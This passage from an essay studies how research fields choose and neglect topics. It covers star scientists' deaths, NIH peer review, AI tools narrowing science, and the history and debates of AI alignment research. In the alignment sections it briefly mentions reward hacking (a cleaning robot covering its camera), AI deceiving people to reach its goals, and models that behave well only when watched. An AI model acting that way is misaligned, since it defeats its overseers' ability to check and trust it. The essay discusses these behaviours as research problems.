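The extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most came from outsiders who had done little work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These papers addressed the subfield's main questions but used more recent ideas, often from outside the subfield, and seldom built on the star's own papers. They did not generally overturn what the star had believed, so Planck's remark about truth and its opponents fits them only loosely.

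The obvious suspicion is that powerful scientists had been blocking outsiders' grants and papers. But only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase came mainly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. It also tended to be smaller in these circumstances:

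- The remaining researchers worked on closely related problems, or cited papers from inside the subfield more often than researchers in other subfields did.
- They formed a tight group of co-authors.
- The star's collaborators sat on grant panels, wrote many editorials or held much of the subfield's funding.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result. The differences between the groups were often not statistically significant, and the deaths did not randomly determine which subfields were tight-knit or open.

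Nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. They may have censored themselves because they feared a hostile reception, or they may have avoided competing with a star they expected to solve the next problem first and take the credit. The subfields themselves were respectable, so at most the outsiders were avoiding a particular approach to them.

It is also unclear whether science gained. The newcomers did not publish more overall, because they moved effort from other subjects. The effect was small when the star died at an advanced age, which suggests that retirements may do little to open up a field. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, and point out that a dominant scientist may help a young field by getting people to share assumptions and methods.

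### Random reviewers at a medical school

In ordinary peer review, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects the proposal or the reviewer. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by taking over part of a real competition at an American medical school. The school had invited ideas for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each.

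Boudreau and his co-authors recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases. Each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 ratings. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was rating them. The twelve best ideas won $2,500 each and became the basis for a later round with $1 million in grants.

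The experimenters measured how close each evaluator was to each proposal by comparing the medical keywords on the evaluator's past papers with those a librarian had given the proposal. Closer evaluators gave lower scores, with a difference of about one point between the smallest and greatest distances. This is a large effect, since scores for the same proposal typically varied by 1.7 points after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was. Differences between the proposals can't explain it, because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random.

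Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores to proposals close to their own work because they notice more faults in them. The experts don't seem to have been marking down competitors, since they weren't especially hard on the very closest proposals, or on close ones that were also novel. If only the closest expert had judged each proposal, its rank out of 150 would have changed by about 32 places on average.

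Proposals on neglected topics may therefore score better with evaluators who know nothing about the subject than with those who work on it. But all the proposals in this competition concerned a respectable group of diseases, and evaluators could not see the authors' names, so they had little occasion to show contempt for a topic or a person.

The result for novelty is weaker. The experimenters ranked the proposals by the share of their keyword pairs that had never occurred together in any PubMed article. They could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for the proposal's subject, length and references, and for the author's publications. They had this information only for applicants from the school, which left 689 scores. After the adjustments, the most novel proposal was predicted to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this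 penalty, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, and they found that adding more of them did not weaken the result. But each proposal had about 14 evaluators, so the 689 scores come from only about fifty proposals, a small number to support so many adjustments. Even if the penalty is real, very novel proposals might deserve lower scores on average, and the experimenters concede that they can't rule this out.

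### Grants up for renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined a much larger set of NIH decisions in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* Their data cover 103,164 periods of funding between 1980 and 2015, all under R01 grants, the standard NIH award for a scientist who runs a laboratory. When an R01 grant ends, the scientist can compete to renew it, and about 45% of these grants continued.

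In the revised version of their paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as the choice of a project whose possible outcomes are more widely spread, less well understood or less well charted than those of the alternatives. They had no access to the proposals, so they estimated risk in four ways from the papers that the first period of funding had produced. The last column comes from the earlier version, and compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth after adjusting for the scientist, the institution and the grant:

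| Measure of risk | What it captures | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work without citing what it was based on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Pairs of keywords that are new to this scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Pairs of keywords that nobody else funded through the same panel that year was using | 4.0 points lower |

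Scientists whose work looked riskier, by any of the four measures, were less likely to keep their grants. The drop was larger for new investigators, who are hurt most by losing a grant, and tended to be larger in more novel research. It seemed smaller for members of the national academies.

Of these measures, standing out comes closest to capturing work on unpopular questions, and it has the smallest penalty. Unpopular here means only that few others are studying the question. The NIH had also already funded every project at least once, so the data leave out proposals that a panel found unacceptable from the beginning.

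Two of the measures depend on later citations of the papers. A grant that produced one excellent paper and one poor one counts as risky, even if its holder chose a safe project and did part of it badly. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt present their figures as correlations for reasons like these. The result for pivoting is a little more secure than the others, because scientists who announced a change of direction in their original proposal and then made it faced a similar penalty.

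Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether reviewers were right to prefer safer work by looking at how often patents cited papers from renewed grants. If reviewers had held all grants to the same standard, the risky and safe ones they renewed should have been about equally useful. Patents cited the riskier ones more often, which suggests that risky work had to be better to be renewed. For extreme outcomes, though, the advantage reversed after an adjustment for how productive the first period had been. A fairer test would also compare only the grants that were barely renewed, since a few outstanding risky projects can raise the average.

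Novelty had the opposite effect from risk, as grants with more novel papers were more likely to win renewal. This seems to contradict the medical school's competition, but the two studies defined novelty differently. The medical school study counted a pair of keywords as new if no published article had ever combined them, while the NIH study counted a pair as new if it was first used within the previous three years. A combination that other scientists have just started using may be a sign of fashion, and reviewers could easily like fashionable work while distrusting something nobody has tried.

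### Proposals that divide the reviewers

Grant agencies usually average reviewers' scores. On the NIH's scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), a proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one with scores of 1, 2 and 6. If novel ideas tend to split opinion, an agency that funds only the proposals with the best averages will rarely choose them, because one reviewer's bad score can keep a proposal from being funded even when the others rate it highly.

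Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of active biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different patterns of scores. The researchers tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, rather than judging by the average score alone. This makes sense if a great success is worth far more than a failed grant costs, but less so if the hostile reviewer has found a real flaw that the others missed. The researchers were also answering a survey, so they were not responsible for any money spent.

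Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores varied no more for the most novel proposals at the medical school than for the others, so a rule that favoured split decisions might help controversial proposals without helping novel ones. The rule could matter more for proposals on taboo topics, if at least one reviewer was willing to support them.

Existing trials cannot settle how to turn reviewers' separate opinions into a decision. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed the published experiments that randomised some part of real peer review at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and found that few had tested this.

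### Experts and editors who favour good work

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), by the economist Danielle Li, gives funders a reason to be cautious about replacing close experts and established scientists with impartial strangers, even if close experts are harsh and established scientists keep outsiders away. Li studied about 100,000 NIH applications and identified applicants whose work was linked by citations to that of review panel members. Panels have permanent and temporary members with similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li could therefore compare applicants who had the same number of links to the panel but different numbers to its permanent members.

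Applicants with more links to permanent panel members were more likely to get funding than later citations of their work seemed to justify. But panels were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in the areas their members knew. Li estimated that the benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism. Excluding everyone with an interest in the subject could therefore make funding decisions worse.

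Closeness to an evaluator lowered a proposal's score in the medical school's competition but improved an applicant's chances in Li's study. NIH panels know who the applicants are and discuss the applications together, so members can defend people from their own area. The medical school's evaluators worked alone and were not told the applicants' names. Both findings could be right if experts are more critical of work they know well but also favour applicants they know.

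A panel with nobody from a neglected area has no member who favours the area and none who can recognise its best work. Proposals from that area would do badly even if no one on the panel was biased against it. Citations are a doubtful guide to the quality of such work, since few people work in the area and might cite it.

Journals provide more evidence against a general dislike of novelty. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors preferred novel papers even when reviewers' recommendations were similar.

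They also measured how conventional most of a paper's references were. The most conventional fifth of papers had an advantage of 16.3 points, so a paper did best with a few unusual combinations among mostly conventional references. As at the medical school, reviewers did not consistently disagree more about novel work.

Journals are more receptive to novelty than grant panels, perhaps because their reviewers judge finished experiments, while panels have to guess whether an experiment will succeed. But *Cell*'s records omit scientists who didn't submit because they expected rejection. An unusual combination of references is also a poor indicator of disapproval, since a parapsychologist who cites only parapsychology journals would look conventional.

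### AI tools and the range of topics

New tools can change which questions are easy to study. In January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

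AI-assisted research, however, covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and his co-authors used each paper's text to place it in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and found that AI-assisted research covered 4.63% less of that space than other research. Papers that followed up the same AI-assisted work also cited one another less, which the team interprets as a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with each other.

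AI tools need data, so they probably draw scientists towards questions with plenty of it. This would be streetlighting again, on a larger scale than with the genes. Scientists who use AI also publish more, which makes the problem worse by giving young scientists good reason to pick questions that suit the tools.

The 4.63% fall is small, and well-funded laboratories may have been more likely both to adopt AI and to work on popular subjects. Most of the papers also predate today's AI agents, which can do much more than analyse a large dataset. A tool that made it cheap to collect new data could widen the range of topics instead.

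## How AI alignment became respectable, and which of its directions prospered

Alignment research started outside the universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, helped found a small American institute later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he decided it would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. People who shared this worry argued about it on mailing lists and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed similar arguments in academic papers.

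Most AI researchers ignored the early arguments for working on alignment. The arguments were informal and concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. They also sounded like science fiction, so anyone who repeated them risked looking like a crank.

Holden Karnofsky, who later directed much of the field's philanthropic funding, heard MIRI's case in 2007 and did not accept it. His own objection was that advanced AI might be a tool with no goals. But he later wrote that MIRI's lack of endorsements from relevant experts had influenced him most, and that many people he spoke to found its views silly. His reliance on other people's judgment resembles an informational cascade.

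### An open letter that left out extinction

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a best-seller. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. It also published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands eventually signed, including the heads of industrial laboratories. The letter did not mention extinction, which made it easier to sign. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, mostly for research grants, so academics could get money for safety work without leaving their universities.

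Many researchers still laughed at the idea. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Karnofsky changed his mind after prominent people praised *Superintelligence*, and his foundation, Open Philanthropy, made its first grant in the area in 2015. The opinions of respected people prompted this change without any new experiment, and such opinions can be enough to end a cascade.

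### Rewriting the problem for machine-learning researchers

In 2016 Dario Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence made the discussion too speculative, so they wrote about accidents. Their main example was a cleaning robot with five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
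- Reward hacking: if the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it may cover its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the owner has no time to check every decision, such as whether a stray object is rubbish.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

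*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces three of these problems to the older worries. Side effects correspond to Bostrom's story of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Reward hacking corresponds to Yudkowsky's scenarios of AI that deceives people to reach its goals. Scalable oversight corresponds to the problem of supervising something more intelligent than its supervisors. A researcher could work on any of the five without believing in superintelligence, and could test ideas on existing programs.

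Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors wrote a similar paper in 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A year later, in a post written with one co-author on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, Hendrycks explained that the paper was for academics. Much of that audience, the post said, "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post then went through many of the same problems and explained how work on each might help to prevent a catastrophe.

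Edward Fry had done much the same with his Bell test. Hendrycks left out a reason for the research but published it elsewhere under his own name, so his self-censorship was mild. The need to persuade machine-learning researchers could also influence which problems people worked on. The forum post rates research areas for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and it gives identical ratings to honesty (a model asserts only what it holds to be true) and power-averseness (a model avoids gaining more power than it needs). Hendrycks predicted that honesty would soon be less neglected because it was "a very easy sell to the ML community". He made no such prediction for power-averseness, which only a handful of people were studying and which might make models less valuable to companies and armies. Research on detecting lies in language models did grow quickly over the next few years.

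### What surveys of AI researchers show

AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the community around MIRI, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The wording of its questions makes some difference to the answers:

| Year | People surveyed | Outcome they judged | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |
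| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | Some of the 2,778 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | Some of the 2,778 | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Extinction from loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate was higher. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the figures are rough impressions.

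*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in support of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. In that survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher, and the other 62% put it below 10%. Only about 15% of the people invited replied.

The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years, even though alignment's reputation improved greatly. Opinions about the research changed more. AI Impacts also showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, that a system pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about may sacrifice that thing completely. The share who thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. But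 most respondents in 2016 thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and respondents in 2023 still did not generally think it more valuable.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, reports that many had little exposure to basic safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. Ignorance may cause the lack of concern, but people who already find the subject silly are also unlikely to read about it.

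### The 2023 statement and the position in 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could talk to an AI system that seemed to understand them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had not used the word "extinction". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the 2023 statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

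Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely. At 75 and famous, he had much less to lose than a doctoral student. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the statement, though the poll's sponsor campaigns for AI regulation. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed agreed.

By 2026 alignment had become a normal part of AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to summarise what AI researchers worldwide agree the field should study. It also describes safety and risk as a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI, so the work now has commercial value.

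Some people have since become less worried. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), however, guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work on alignment is done.

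Critics of AI alignment now go into technical detail as well, writing papers where they once made jokes about Mars, which is a sign that the field has some standing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), for example, questions the field's assumptions and asks what else the effort spent on particular methods could have achieved.

### Where the people and money went

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, used an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on AI in general. About 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team. Stephen McAleese, who had made the estimate of 300, counted again in 2025 and found roughly 600 technical researchers, plus 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies, since a company employee who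 makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests could be classed as a safety researcher or a product engineer.

Open Philanthropy was the largest private funder in the early years. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 and Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley about ten times as much. In 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million, university groups got almost $10 million, and OpenAI got $30 million in return for a seat on its board. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

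Prestige and personal ties may have influenced these grants, but the foundation also examined the work. In 2016 it asked outside academics to review MIRI's papers and was left with strong reservations. It raised the grant in 2017, partly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed one paper very favourably, and in 2020 it gave MIRI $7.7 million. One of its programme officers had also argued that MIRI's approach would attract few new people because few AI researchers supported it. That is a sensible point about recruitment, but acting on it can keep an approach small simply because it is unpopular.

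Companies had a commercial reason to fund some alignment work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano and others developed the method partly as a step towards supervising more capable systems, but it also made language models much easier to use. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The method became a standard part of building chatbots.

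### Interpretability and agent foundations

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls this the most respected direction in alignment. A student can start with a small model and a single graphics processor, and machine-learning researchers find the question interesting whatever they think about the risk of extinction from AI. By late 2024, some people in the field thought too many newcomers were choosing it.

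Many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, networks meant to break down a model's internal activity into features a person can name. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these features were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give such work lower priority. A team that was only following fashion would probably have continued the work or not published the result.

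Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for any agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions. In one well-known result, MIRI researchers and their collaborators showed how two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely, because each can prove that the other will cooperate. Results like this apply to idealised agents, and nobody has found a way to use them on a neural network with billions of parameters.

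In 2020 MIRI, the main organization working on agent foundations, announced that its newer research had largely failed. Yudkowsky, one of its leaders, wrote in 2022 that humanity would probably not solve alignment in time. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public campaigning, and its agent foundations team left to continue its work elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist MIRI once supported, commented on the 2024 LessWrong post *The Field of AI Alignment* that many people took MIRI's giving up to mean that every similar approach was doomed. She also blamed MIRI for engaging too little with earlier research.

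Agent foundations lost its best-known supporters at about the same time as the largest funder put more money elsewhere and companies built AI in a way the theory did not describe. Neural networks had also suffered several setbacks by 1969, but people blamed Minsky and Papert's book more than it deserved.

### Wentworth's account of streetlighting

*The Field of AI Alignment* is by John Wentworth, an independent researcher who favours theory. He takes for granted that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, and refers readers who disagree to other posts. He wants to explain how it happened, and uses invented characters to do so:

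1. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows even if somebody has tampered with its sensors. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets small results and carries on.
2. Funders can see that Bob is producing something. They can't easily measure whether it will help humanity survive, so they keep paying him, and people like Bob come to fill the field.
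3. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build powerful AI, but also needs a safety strategy. One expert thinks that alignment is too hard to combine with racing. Another's views leave some room for it, so the company adopts a version of those.
4. Carol works on the same problem as Alice. She notices that tampering could hide the very failures she needs to learn from, and wonders whether she could manage without reliable sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, for example that the easier work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.
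5. Most recruits come through effective altruism clubs at universities. Wentworth thinks that a typical science undergraduate lacks the technical background to make a start on the hard problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc and let them form a largely separate community.

The first two steps are plausible because research on human genes shows a similar pattern. But Wentworth offers no count of grants or careers. He also admits that the selection would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones to study. His account could therefore be entirely correct about why the field looks as it does without showing that anyone has chosen badly.

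### Replies to Wentworth

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, rejecting real work because it falls short of an ideal. Gao agreed that much alignment research is streetlighting, but thought the same was true of AI research in general. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading AI conference contribute nothing towards general intelligence, yet AI has advanced very quickly. Linguists once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning, but the networks turned out to be major progress.

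Wentworth answered that bad work is normal, but in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that this had been true of AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with size when it first appeared. Gao picked these examples knowing how they turned out, so they are open to survivorship bias. The two agreed that interpretability might eventually produce useful results, although Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the world seems to have.

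Other critics think experiments are the best way to make progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that basically all progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has been empirical, and doubts that abstract work on decision theory will solve alignment. The claim about deep learning goes slightly too far, because backpropagation is an application of calculus. A bigger difficulty is that ordinary tests, which show at once whether a change makes a model better at recognising photographs, will not reveal that a model behaves well only when people are watching.

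Theorists also have trouble getting feedback. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that they have few ways to tell whether they are approaching something useful or only producing attractive mathematics. Another noted that if good work shows no visible results for years, funders can hardly tell whom to support. A reader who later reviewed the post argued that much of the supposed streetlighting is a sensible preference for solvable problems.

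Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception, but he still called Wentworth's post an unfair and uninformed dismissal of a lot of solid work. He worried that it would make theory harder to promote. He also wrote a parody in which a researcher called John chooses "provocative dismissal" over careful reading because it lets him write from an armchair. The complaint is fair, since Wentworth had said he would not argue with individual research programmes in the post.

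One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel argued that even if experimental work is valuable, far more people now do it, so an extra researcher might contribute more by working on theory. This is the first half of what it takes for a direction to be wrongly neglected. It can be true even if everyone's work is useful, but only if an extra person could make progress on the theoretical problems.

### Ngo on the price of being understood

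Richard Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does research in agent foundations. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) discusses the drawbacks of translating alignment for machine-learning researchers. By "ontology" he means the basic concepts people use to describe a subject. In older machine learning, an AI system's goal was whatever reward function its designer gave it, so even the idea of instructing it in English did not fit the field's concepts.

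Ngo thinks that translation into machine learning's terms sometimes damaged alignment researchers' ideas. They had worried that a system might acquire goals of its own during training, and they presented this to machine-learning researchers as "goal misgeneralization". The term suggests that there is one correct way to generalise from the training examples and that the system has missed it. Ngo objects that the examples do not determine one. He also criticises OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, for staying within machine learning's concepts.

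He includes himself in the criticism, since he wrote a well-known paper to explain alignment in the language of deep learning and now values it much less. He wishes he had protected the ideas until they were better developed. But he accepts that machine-learning researchers pushed their alignment colleagues to be more precise, and that explaining alignment in deep-learning terms may have helped Owain Evans's experiments on how models use facts from their training.

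Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts, gives a history of the past decade of alignment. He believes that early alignment researchers thought unusually clearly about advanced AI, and that the field gave up some of this clarity to win over prestigious people and fit in with machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an early step, followed by Christiano's "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that developers will build powerful AI without any new insight into intelligence. Ngo agrees that events have supported this assumption, but he objects to the research that followed because "alignment research" came to mean almost anything that made language models more useful.

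Ngo's main example is a 2021 paper from Anthropic about training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that Anthropic had to invent the assistant before it could align it. Human feedback was meant to lead to better ways of supervising AI, but he thinks these mostly never arrived. Christiano disputes part of this history and says ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversation. Ngo makes an exception for Anthropic's early interpretability work, which he admires. He also accuses the field of keeping quiet about the conduct of AI companies.

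### Objections to Ngo

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did early work on decision theory, thinks that Ngo is too kind to the field's founders. Around 2013 MIRI planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI with good values. The earliest clear retraction Dai could find came much later, so more money for MIRI in 2016 might have funded an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still in place in 2016, and added that its first step was to solve agent foundations, so a failure there would have done little harm. Dai's evidence for the later date was partly a former employee's recollection. But if people at MIRI could be badly wrong about strategy, their early clarity about AI is a weaker reason to trust their choice of research.

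An early contributor to agent foundations, whose result on cooperating programs others built on, sees little connection between the field and the AI that companies are building. He calls the field "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. His opinion deserves some weight because he loves the work and has no obvious reason to belittle it.

Another reader doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. But those are famous successes, so survivorship bias is a problem here too. Others asked whether a deep theory of intelligence would also help people build more powerful AI, which is the fault Ngo finds in work on human feedback.

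The argument about translation drew objections too. One commenter on Ngo's post about ontologies agreed that the weak-to-strong research had not worked out, but said its purpose had been to let machine-learning researchers contribute. The same commenter thought describing models as characters or personas, one of the alternatives Ngo praises, had produced stories nobody could test. Another commenter thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until everyone agreed on what "alignment" means.

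As with the reworded grant applications that Kempner studied, the question is whether the research changed along with the words. Ngo claims that in alignment it did. His examples show that some concepts changed but cannot show what people would have discovered with the old ones.

### Telling fashion from judgement

If judgement is guiding the field, researchers should leave a popular method when it fails. DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders is one example, and a few more would be better evidence than essays. If methods kept attracting funding and new researchers after repeatedly failing in fair comparisons, that would count as fashion.

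Wentworth suggests asking whether work will still be relevant once other parts of the problem have changed. Researchers can test a version of this today by recording which methods they expect to keep working, then trying them unchanged on models several generations newer. If methods from 2023 still catch deception in the models of 2026, the charge of streetlighting is weaker. Success would not disprove the charge, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist.

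Agent foundations also needs a test, and its supporters could set one by naming in advance a question about real neural networks that their theory should answer and that ordinary experiments have not. Some theorists have begun to compare mathematical predictions with what happens inside trained models. If these attempts kept failing, the field's lack of funding would look more justified.

To help test whether Wentworth is right about selection, someone could follow a few hundred newcomers and record which problems they began with, why they changed and who funded them next. If people mostly leave theory because they are stuck, as Alice did, the difficulty of the work explains its decline. If many leave because no one will hire them, even though other theorists recognise their progress, the field is losing work for reasons other than merit.

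## Topics that alignment researchers have avoided

Alignment researchers have avoided some topics that were no harder to start on than interpretability. Their avoidance was protective if they feared that discussing the topic would harm other people, and reputational if they feared losing standing, a job or funding.

People rarely admit to protecting their own reputation, so it helps to look at what they do. Researchers who will discuss a topic only anonymously are probably protecting themselves, because publishing a dangerous idea anonymously doesn't make it less dangerous. Researchers who say they are keeping quiet to prevent harm are more believable if their silence loses them credit or money than if it helps them keep a job.

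Most of the evidence comes from participants' own accounts, often given years later, and many of these participants have a side in current disputes. This evidence is weaker than Kempner's or Clark's surveys, in which many academics answered the same questions.

### Slowing down AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace wrote that people who fear AI could kill everyone had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing its development. In her experience, they readily agreed not to speed AI up themselves, but answered "of course not" to slowing it down and gave it no further thought. She found this odd because many of them had hoped to design a perfectly safe superhuman AI, which is itself an ambitious plan.

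Grace, who also ran AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, had collected the reasons people gave:

- Slowing AI in the United States would let less careful countries or companies take the lead.
- Nobody could get the whole world to cooperate.
- Fast progress now might be safer, because it would prevent a more sudden jump later.
- A campaign for slower progress would cost safety researchers the goodwill of the people building AI.

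Most of these are arguments about whether slowing AI would do any good. The worry about goodwill also involves reputation. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see people like him as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo". She also suspected less respectable motives, such as a wish to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring.

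Against the argument about losing a race, Grace offered a simple game. Two sides each have 10 units of wealth, and building powerful AI costs 1 unit. If anyone builds it, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. If the world survives and only one side has built it, that side takes the other's wealth. Your expected gains are:

| | The other side builds | The other side waits |
|---|---|---|
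| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so if both are waiting, neither has a reason to start. More generally, if *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so a side whose rival waits should also wait once *p* exceeds 45%. Above 90%, it should wait whatever its rival does.

The median AI researcher in Grace's surveys put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, which is below the game's 45% threshold and so favors racing. But the game counts extinction as a loss of only ten times the cost of the project, which Grace acknowledges is unrealistic. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold falls to about 0.9%. The game doesn't settle whether to race, but it shows that the argument for racing depends on how likely extinction is and how large a loss it would be, which people who dismissed slowing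 AI would have needed to discuss.

Grace described only her own corner of a large community, and she noted that people did study some versions of slowing AI under other names, such as shifting effort from dangerous research to safer research. The blogger Scott Alexander had also published arguments against it earlier that year, so the subject was not completely off limits.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter did not mention extinction. In a much bolder letter in March 2023, the institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. The leading companies did not pause, but many more people were now publicly debating whether they should. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the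 public strongly supported it.

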